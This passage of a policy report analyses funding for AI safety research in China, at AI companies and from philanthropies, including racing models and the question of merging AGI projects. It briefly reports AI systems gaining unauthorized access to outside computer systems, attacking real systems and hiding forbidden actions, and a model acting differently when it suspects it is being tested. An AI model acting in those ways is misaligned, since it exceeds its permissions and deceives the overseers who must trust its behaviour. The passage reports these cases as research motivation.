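The program has therefore moved away from its title, but less than these counts suggest. Applying AI to science was one of its three aims from the beginning and already accounted for five of the 12 directions in 2022. The change was also uneven, since 2024 had unusually few applications. The number of directions also doesn't show where the money went. If the NSFC divided each type of award evenly among the directions listed for it, research on understanding or securing models would have received 6 to 7 million yuan in 2023 (about 15% of the total), about 2.4 million in 2025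 (5% or less), and 3 to 5 million in 2026 (about 15% of a much smaller total).

Some of the applications are also neglected areas of research. Rare diseases affect too few people to attract many companies, so a diagnostic model for them may be a better use of public money than another study of how to train language models. But counting the whole program as spending on interpretability would overstate China's effort several times over.

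### The 2024 call on governance and security

The NSFC may have moved its funding for security research elsewhere instead of ending it. In November 2024, two months before the first guide without a security direction, it opened a separate call on the frontiers of AI. According to NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* (2024), the NSFC listed inadequate governance and safety among China's weaknesses in AI, along with high costs and a shortage of major discoveries. The call offered 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 projects on 12 topics.

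Three of the topics came under governance and security:

- how to evaluate whether interaction between people and AI is trustworthy;
- the theory of models that are secure and controllable by design;
- how to recognize AI-generated content and align it with ethical values.

If the money were split equally, these three would get nearly 9 million yuan, or about $1.2 million. That is more than the explainable-AI program probably set aside for understanding and security in 2025 and 2026 combined.

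The second topic is closest to AI safety research as the term is used elsewhere. The third is more ambiguous. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) points out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A policy document that uses it may be about keeping AI under human control, protecting computers from hackers or keeping forbidden content off the internet.

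The projects run for only two years, and the last ones end on December 31, 2026. Two years is enough time to develop an existing idea but hardly enough to start a research group on a new subject.

### Safety in the AI megaproject

The national AI megaproject has much more money. The science ministry planned 534 million yuan of central funding for 21 tasks in its *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), and 472 million for 16 tasks in its *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022). Each sum is more than twice what the explainable-AI program offered in its five calls combined. One of the 2022 tasks was research on legislation for trustworthy AI.

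The first call of 2026 opened in June. Almost all the tasks in the megaproject office's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026) are about using AI for scientific discovery.

| Task | Planned projects |
|---|---|
| AI agents for nine areas of science | up to 18 |
| Data tools for ten disciplines | 10 |
| Data from large research facilities | up to 10 |
| Storage for scientific data | 1 |
| Programming tools for Chinese computing hardware | 1 |
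| Detecting and repairing scientific hallucinations | 3 |

The last task is the only one mainly about safety. The teams will build tools that spot invented citations, contaminated data, and experiments that could not work or that break the laws of nature. The tools must also handle attackers who tamper with the software an AI agent uses, and groups of agents that repeat and magnify each other's mistakes. Within two years, the tools should catch at least 90% of false citations and reduce the average rate of hallucinations (false statements that an AI model presents as fact) in their main uses by at least 15%.

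Three teams will compete on this task, which is better than relying on one. But most of the work is on ordinary reliability, which companies already have a reason to pay for. They have less reason to pay for work on the problems with agents, since an error can spread to people who never bought the product.

The funding terms make the work even more dependent on commercial interest. Each of the six tasks requires at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan from the central government. In 2021, the usual ratio for applied tasks was two to one, though two agricultural projects required four to one. Basic theory was not on that year's list of tasks that needed matching money. The higher ratio makes it even harder for a university group to take part if it plans to give its results away.

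The megaproject is more open to younger researchers than the NSFC program. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) explains that researchers with a doctorate can lead a project without a senior title. Foreign scientists employed in mainland China can also lead one, as they could in the 2025 round (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative*, 2025). Scientists can generally take part in only two large national projects at a time. This limit spreads the money among more people, but it also means a scientist who joins a safety project may have to give up a better-funded one.

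The call covers only the projects the government chose to publish, so the megaproject may support other safety work. But it does show how safety ranks among the published tasks. Up to 18 teams will build science agents, and each team must attract at least 30,000 users and produce at least five scientific breakthroughs. The safety tools are meant largely to make those agents dependable.

### An association without a research budget

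China has had a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes since February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in Paris during an international AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing universities and research centers with its hub at Tsinghua University. Its main job is to represent China in discussions abroad, and it also advises the government.

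The association can bring experts together, but there is no sign that it can pay for research. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Some of the association's members test AI models, for example to see whether the models would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but these members did so before the association existed and decide for themselves how much testing to do.

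Several groups had competed to become China's safety institute, and forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose among them. The members still make their own decisions, but they have no shared budget, so nobody can step in when they all overlook the same subject.

The association could still affect funding indirectly. Its experts include Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Both have warned publicly about catastrophic risks. The statement it presented in Paris urged governments to invest more in safety research. The association continues to host discussions, and in July 2026 it held a private one in Shanghai on testing and standards for the most advanced AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

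### Fu Jie's search for money

In January 2024 Sixth Tone interviewed Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who was trying to make the inner workings of advanced AI easier to understand. Fu estimated that safety took up less than 30% of his research time, partly because he could not find enough funding, especially from industry. He said many people in the field relied on "self-motivation or voluntary investment of their time and effort". He also worried that the work did little for a researcher's career.

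The explainable-AI program had been running for more than a year by then. It may not have helped Fu much, since as a visiting scholar he might not have had the senior title it required, and its approach to explainability differed from his. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, said at the time that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research, including through NSFC grants. The NSFC's figures support this, since its 2023 call probably offered about $1 million for understanding and securing models.

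Fu's account is one person's experience, and it is almost three years old. Some things have improved since then. The NSFC issued its special call ten months after the interview, and the megaproject added its three hallucination projects in 2026. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks in September 2026.

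The new money is still small and does not closely match Fu's work. The special call stopped taking applications in December 2024, and the hallucination projects need four times their central government funding from other sources. Official priorities remain mostly economic. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the draft plan promised safe and orderly development but put the spread of AI through the economy first, with a target of 90% by 2030. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. An official who holds that view would see less need for research on how AI might escape control.

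Industry money, which Fu found especially hard to get, still seems to go mainly to other subjects. NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026) describes a company fund that gives 300,000 yuan to each one-year project. The fund has three headings, which are foundation models, AI agents, and model efficiency combined with world simulation. None of them is dedicated to safety, though individual topics may touch on it.

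Besides these special programs, some of the NSFC's ordinary grants surely support interpretability. Fu's difficulty shows that such grants did not reach everyone who wanted to do this work, but it doesn't show how many people they did reach.

### Counting safety articles

Publications give a rough idea of how much safety research Chinese scientists do, regardless of who funds it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted English-language articles on AI safety published between 2019 and 2024. ETO counts an article for every country where at least one author works, so a joint Chinese-American article counts for both.

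| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Share of world total | 21% | 12% |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Highly cited articles | 1,643 | 916 |

The six-year totals don't show how quickly China was catching up. If both countries' output grew at a steady rate, the United States went from about 1,500 articles in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, while China went from about 460 to 2,100, or about 85% of the American level. Most of this growth happened before the NSFC's special call, so the call can't have caused it. University salaries, ordinary grants and the unpaid effort that Fu described probably supported much of the work.

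China published 57% as many AI safety articles as the United States, but by most counts it publishes more AI articles overall, so safety appears to make up a smaller share of its AI research. If China published one and a half times as many AI articles as the United States, for example, safety's share would be less than two-fifths of the American share. A precise comparison would need overall totals that exclude articles in Chinese, as the safety counts do.

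Leaving out Chinese-language work makes China's safety count too low, though it is hard to know by how much. Both countries' counts are too high as measures of work on severe risks, because they use a broad meaning of "safety". ETO's percentages imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide, far more than researchers have written about losing control of AI. Robert Bosch, a German company best known for car parts, is among the ten companies with the most articles, which suggests the count includes much work on the reliability of everyday products.

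The number of articles also doesn't measure their importance. One method that reliably detected deception in AI models would be more important than thousands of minor improvements to image classifiers. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance too, because they reflect attention from other researchers, who may neglect a subject themselves. About 14% of each country's safety articles were highly cited, so the two countries are closer by that measure than by their averages. Tsinghua University had 145 highly cited articles, more than any other organization.

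The gap is much wider among companies. Six of the ten companies with the most safety articles are American, and together they published 1,331. The three Chinese companies on the list, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, published 363. These companies account for at most about 11% of the American total and 5% of the Chinese total, since joint articles may be counted more than once. Companies often keep their research private, so their real share may be higher in both countries. But the difference fits Fu's experience that Chinese industry was an especially poor source of safety funding.

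## Safety and interpretability research inside AI companies

Companies publish only a small share of the world's AI safety articles, but a few of them own the most capable models. Outsiders can usually study the answers such a model gives, but not the calculations that produced them. Much interpretability research therefore depends on Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. If Nelson and Arrow are right, these companies will spend too little on work that mostly benefits other people. All three nevertheless employ safety researchers, and their reasons for doing so affect which problems the researchers study.

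### Why a company pays for safety research

Some safety research improves a company's own products. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. A company that sells AI agents to businesses has to find out why its models do this, whether or not anyone else benefits.

AI companies also have reason to study the dangers of their models because understanding them makes a public scandal less likely and gives the companies more to say when lawmakers write the rules. Safety research probably helps with recruitment too, since researchers who worry about AI may not want to work where nobody studies its risks.

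The founders' beliefs matter most for research with no foreseeable product. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* covers futures in which safety problems are easy to solve and others in which safe systems are extremely difficult to build. Customers have little reason to pay for work on the difficult case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about the chance to understand AI systems "before models reach an overwhelming level of power".

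Anthropic's legal structure gives these beliefs some protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects most of the board. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

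This structure lets the directors fund unprofitable research but doesn't specify how much. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. Research that depends on a few people's beliefs is no longer secure if those people change their minds or lose control of the company.

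Amodei argues that one company's example can improve the whole industry, which he calls a "race to the top". In an October 2026 exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin questioned whether Anthropic was living up to this. Amodei replied with a list of steps that had cost the company business, including strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of a powerful model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's concerns included enormous computing deals and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

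The biological filters are good evidence that Anthropic will accept some cost to protect people who aren't its customers. But most of Amodei's examples are about selling models and lobbying governments, so they are weaker evidence of what research the company will fund.

### Which topics the researchers study

Anthropic's *Research* page lists the number of posts by each of its teams. These numbers give a rough picture of the research done at one company with an unusual interest in safety.

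| Team | Posts | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 | Keeping models helpful, honest and harmless |
| Frontier Red Team | 39 | Testing the limits of what models can do |
| Interpretability | 35 | How language models work internally |
| Engineering | 30 | Making Claude reliable |
| Societal Impacts | 30 | How AI affects people |
| Economics | 28 | Effects on workers, firms and economies |
| Science | 20 | Using AI to speed up research |

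Customers benefit directly from engineering and much of the alignment work. The red team's tests help the company decide what it can safely release and what to tell governments. The 58 posts on society and economics, about a quarter of the total, have a less obvious commercial purpose, though they may help the company's reputation. Interpretability accounts for 15% of the posts.

None of the seven teams is dedicated to developing a safer kind of system to replace large language models, or to the safety of other developers' models. Trout expected companies to neglect exploratory work on replacements most, and Anthropic would also be undermining its own main product by doing it. Individual posts may deal with either subject, and posts range from short notes to major papers, so the post counts don't show how Anthropic divides its money.

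Companies' choices of topic also influence researchers elsewhere. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another, which makes it more likely that companies share blind spots. The study identified funding from papers' acknowledgments, so it missed any funding not listed there, and it did not examine safety research separately.

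### How the interpretability teams changed direction

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Chris Olah, who later helped found Anthropic, led some of the early work at OpenAI. The most ambitious researchers wanted to reverse-engineer a model completely by breaking it into parts that each stood for something recognizable, then tracing how the parts combined to produce an answer. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published large collections of such parts, extracted from their models with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

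Google DeepMind's team then found that sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks. In December 2025 Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were changing strategy to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and to measure progress with stand-in tasks that give quick feedback. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead.

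In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described an example from Anthropic that had influenced the decision. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for bad behavior. It did well but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so the good results might not have carried over to real use. The interpretability team found patterns inside the model associated with this suspicion and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The team learned something that ordinary tests had missed, without having to understand the whole model.

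Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on December 3, 2026, that the team had shifted from trying to understand models fully toward research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also has new projects on how models think at different levels of detail. Lindsey gave several reasons for the change:

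- Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking".
- Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more.
- Anthropic wanted to predict how its training would affect a model's behavior in new situations.

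Companies therefore do reasonably well on the third test, whether funding changes with the evidence. Both teams changed course within a few years, while Japan's planners kept building machines for logic programming long after ordinary computers had caught up.

The change also brought the research closer to what a company would pay for anyway. Anthropic needs to investigate Claude's misbehavior to keep selling Claude. A full understanding of neural networks might eventually be worth more to the world, but nobody knows whether it is possible or how long it would take. That makes the older program a better candidate for public money than it was when companies were eager to fund it.

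*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the new approach will gradually push out the old one. Looking inside a model takes more resources than reading its output, but researchers now judge both methods by the same practical tests, so work that does well on the tests survives even if it explains little. One of the post's examples is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic uses to translate Claude's internal numbers into readable text. The translation may include thoughts that the model never had, and researchers can't trace which numbers led to a given explanation.

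The criticism is a fair warning, but under the old approach researchers could label millions of parts without knowing whether this made anyone safer. It would be better to have some teams on each approach. In late 2025 OpenAI published research on small models trained with most of their internal connections removed, which makes the remaining ones much easier to trace. An OpenAI researcher also publicly expressed a personal opinion in favor of continuing the ambitious program. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are now making similar choices, so the field has fewer independent decision-makers than companies.

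The companies share more of this research than one might expect from competitors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading which concepts a model is using partway through its calculations. They released the code and an interactive demonstration, and other researchers can apply the method to any model whose internals are public. Claude's internals aren't public, so outsiders can't check most of what Anthropic reports about Claude. The companies do well on openness, the fourth test, for their methods but poorly for their most important evidence.

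### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) with human intentions over the next four years. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike aimed to solve the main technical problems in that time.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team's computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests.

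The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power is 1 in the first year and doubles each year, to 2, 4 and 8, the four-year total is 15. Safety research that gets 20% of the original amount each year receives 0.2 a year, or 0.8 over the four years. That is about 5% of the total and 2.5% of the last year's computing power.

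Nobody outside OpenAI could check how much the team received, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. Losing prominent researchers harmed OpenAI, especially since Leike soon joined Anthropic, but not enough to make it keep the team. A government or foundation can also break a promise, but its grants usually go to outsiders who can say publicly whether the money arrived.

### What companies have disclosed about money and compute

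Anthropic's securities filings give far more detail about its finances than the public had seen before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company had also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, almost all for computing. These figures don't show how much it spends on safety research. The best available evidence on this is about shares of computing power, or compute.

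| Quantity | Share | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's part of Anthropic's research compute | About 6% | Disclosed, for one week in 2026 |
| Paying customers' part of Anthropic's compute spending, 2025 | At most 38% | Financial statements |
| The same, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | Financial statements |
| Research and development's part of OpenAI's compute spending, 2024 | About 75% | Outside estimate |
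| The same, 2025 | About 50% | Outside estimate |
| Capability research, safety research and customers in Gan's model | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed |

Gan assembled these figures. The 5% in the last row is an assumption about a hypothetical company. Anthropic's 6% is real, but it covers only research compute in a single week, which may not be typical. If research took 73% of all compute, safety would have had a little over 4% of the total. Both shares are far below the third of AI research budgets that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024, though their third included work on ethical use as well as safety.

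Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use. It could therefore increase the share for safety research without building new capacity, or reduce it just as quickly.

Compute will matter more for safety research as AI takes over more of the staff's work. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned investors in a filing that it might soon meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". About a week later, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as meaning that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI helps improve its next models. A safety team that wants more compute is therefore competing for it with work that is central to the company's business plan.

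### Where more safety compute could come from

Gan models what a larger share might achieve. In the model, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research for 18 months, during which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in every field. The modeled danger rises with capability, and safety knowledge reduces all later danger.

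Half of the safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If the share is *s*, the company learns at

½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%)

times the rate it would at 5%. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when safety gets a 5% share. Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, safety's share can rise to nearly 15%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Concentrating the extra safety work in the early months lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later and customers lose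 less when the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

The company could take the compute from capability research instead. This would delay better models but also give safety researchers more time before each one arrives. Under Gan's assumptions, if capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, the company gives up less by cutting it.

Anthropic may be above that level, since at least 73% of its compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But the 73% includes free users and internal work, so the share for capability research could be lower. The result also depends heavily on how much customers value extra service, which Gan had to assume. Regulators could use the comparison to identify what information they need, but it is too uncertain to be a basis for choosing which budget to cut.

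### Why more companies can mean less safety

Gan's first model leaves out competitors, who give each company a reason to keep its compute in capability research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, being first is enormously valuable, and AGI might cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of finishing first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

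A much simpler example than theirs shows why the number of companies matters. Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources, divided equally among its companies. A company's chance of winning the prize equals its share of all spending on speed. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe equals the share of the 100 units spent on safety, and a catastrophe makes the prize worthless.

If two companies each spend 25 units on speed and 25 on safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and the prize has a 50% chance of surviving, so each company expects 25% of the prize's value. If one company moves a unit from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises to 26 in 51, but the prize's chance of surviving falls to 49%. That company then expects 24.98%, so it has no reason to make the change.

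Now suppose there are four companies, each spending 12.5 on speed and 12.5 on safety. Each expects 12.5% of the prize. A company that moves one unit from safety to speed raises its chance of winning to 13.5 in 51 and its expected share to 12.97%. The others have the same incentive, so they all keep shifting resources until the industry spends 75 on speed and 25 on safety.

With *n* companies, the share going to speed is 1 − 1/*n*.

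| Companies | Spent on speed | Spent on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 67 | 33 |
| 4 | 75 | 25 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 |

A company that shifts a unit from safety to speed gets the full gain in its own chances of winning, but the added danger reduces every company's expected prize. The more rivals there are, the less of that loss falls on the company that caused it. The example ignores the benefits of getting AGI sooner, so it unrealistically implies that a company with no rivals would spend almost nothing on speed.

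Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer companies, each expects to gain from reaching it. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). This may be why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to develop it.

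The number of companies also determines whether giving them all more resources helps. More resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also reduce the danger when there are few companies, because each has room to spend on safety, but they make the race more dangerous when there are many. A government that taxed computing power without considering the number of companies could therefore increase the danger.

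AI companies have to choose between speed and safety because chips are scarce and investors supply money partly because they expect fast progress. They face this choice even though their pool of resources may not be fixed. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

In a second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how large the effect of racing could be by comparing three racing companies with three that follow a common limit on capability research. The racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while the limit stretches it to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, so only the comparison is a result. Requiring every company to use 25% of its compute for safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%.

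In the same model, one company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan's results suggest that such audits can lower the risk somewhat but won't slow the race.

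### When rivals slow down on their own

In September 2026, Amodei publicly called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability research so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea, while critics warned that government intervention could protect the established companies from new competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

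Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two companies that care only about profit might slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from zero to a maximum. Safety advances at a fixed rate slower than that maximum. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of disaster, which stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

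Suppose two companies start with capabilities level with safety, and their profits would grow 20% a year if both raced. If safety advances at half the speed of racing, keeping pace with it would give them 10% growth a year and no risk of disaster. Racing would be worth less to them than keeping pace if it brought a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year.

That makes pacing better for both companies, but each might still try to get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh study a strategy in which a company that falls behind races to catch up. Once the leader is a certain distance ahead of safety, it pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Whether companies keep to this strategy depends mainly on the danger.

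- If the danger is low, the companies race.
- If it is moderate, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The moderate case is the most interesting for governments. A public agreement or a trusted inspector might be enough to get companies to pace themselves instead of racing, even without penalties, if each came to expect the other to hold back.

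Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can develop a stronger AI system privately for several months can build a large lead before its rival responds. Faster progress in safety makes pacing more likely, though it never rules out racing. Since the two companies in the model do no safety research themselves, this is also an argument for publicly funding such research elsewhere, which would reduce the danger of each new system and make it easier for companies to agree to wait.

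The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they would be more cautious if they also cared about everyone else. But they also judge the danger accurately. A company that underestimates the risk may race when it should pause, and a rival that fears that company may do the same.

### One project or several

Another way to end a race is to merge the competitors. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, considers what would happen if a single project did all AGI work in Western countries. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good.

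The main argument for merging, which appears in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, is that a single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could wait for safety research. It could also combine everyone's chips to build a larger lead over China, then use some of that lead to slow down at the most dangerous point. With fewer computer systems to protect and more government help, it might be harder to steal from.

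Each of these benefits is uncertain. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. Pausing might be politically difficult for a project set up to beat China, even with a large lead. Spies would also try harder to steal from the project. Regulation could reduce racing between separate companies without merging them.

Forethought's strongest objection to a single project is that it would concentrate too much power. The project would work closely with the US government and would have no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems to everyone else. A small group could more easily use such systems to seize control. The project's staff might even build an AI that was secretly loyal to a few people, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose it.

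The loss of outside experts matters for safety research too. Competing companies examine each other's models and publish safety work partly to look more responsible than their rivals. Like Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers, several companies whose researchers use different methods are more likely than a single company to notice a dangerous flaw that all advanced models share. A merged project could lose that advantage, and its leaders could keep any finding secret.

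The racing models are also incomplete here. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat safety as something a company can gain by giving up speed, so fewer competitors generally look better. But if the difficult part is discovering which safety methods work, several groups have an advantage over one. Merging five companies into three might reduce racing while keeping some independent checks, but merging three into one would remove them all.

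A government could also leave the companies separate and add a cautious public project. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can improve safety in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private developers to be more careful. The project would add an independent group of researchers with access to an advanced model, but it could also become another competitor if officials came to care more about winning.

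If governments merged the projects, they could require the combined project to admit outside evaluators and let many companies sell services based on its models. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a single powerful project could stop following them and its customers would have no rival to switch to. Companies that compete have to give customers good access or lose them to a rival.

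## Grants from philanthropies and pooled public funds

For years, researchers who wanted to study advanced AI without working for the companies that make it relied on a few wealthy donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving began funding work on risks from advanced AI in 2015, eight years before it helped the US National Science Foundation (NSF) open a program on safe AI.

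### From $250,000 to $1 billion

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the AI safety field was so small at first that Coefficient mostly paid for training programs and new research centers, and let them explore. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to MATS, a summer program that some students were running as a side project. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Coefficient chose this example because it turned out well, but few government programs would have considered the application.

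The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that global spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy alone spent about $73 million in 2022. The table gives Coefficient Giving's own figures for later years, including those in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| What Coefficient counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | Not given |
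| The same, plus security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |

Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, though commitments often cover several years. For example, Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, will receive its latest grant of more than $70 million over two years.

The amount that goes to the hardest problems depends heavily on how those problems are defined. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and oversight at only about $12 million. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder. Longterm Wiki (2026) cites a count of $28 million in recorded technical grants that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test how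 models behave and what they can do. That leaves about $9 million for all other technical work, roughly a twentieth of the $168 million.

### One large donor and many small ones

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a platform for small public grants. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
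|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient provided 72% of the 2025 total and expects to provide 54% in 2026. The Gates Foundation, by comparison, provides about a sixth of the money for neglected diseases. Across the whole list, funding is as concentrated as it would be with 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. These figures are 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares.

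Even 3.0 is probably too high. Some rows count the same money twice, and Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient, including $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Several of the 2026 figures are targets. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its safety grants by November. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

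The field is therefore highly centralized in the first sense, that its money comes from few sources. The choice of topics is less clearly centralized. Coefficient's main call for technical research in 2025 offered about $40 million across 21 areas it had named, but researchers designed their own projects within them. Coefficient also finds many grants through its own research, and in September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to start safety organizations and suggests what they might work on.

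Small grants have more independent decision-makers than large ones. A researcher who needs $50,000 can ask many people. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants, and Manifund lets individual grantmakers act on their own judgment. There are very few options besides Coefficient for a laboratory that needs $70 million. The next option, the OpenAI Foundation, has no way for safety researchers to apply.

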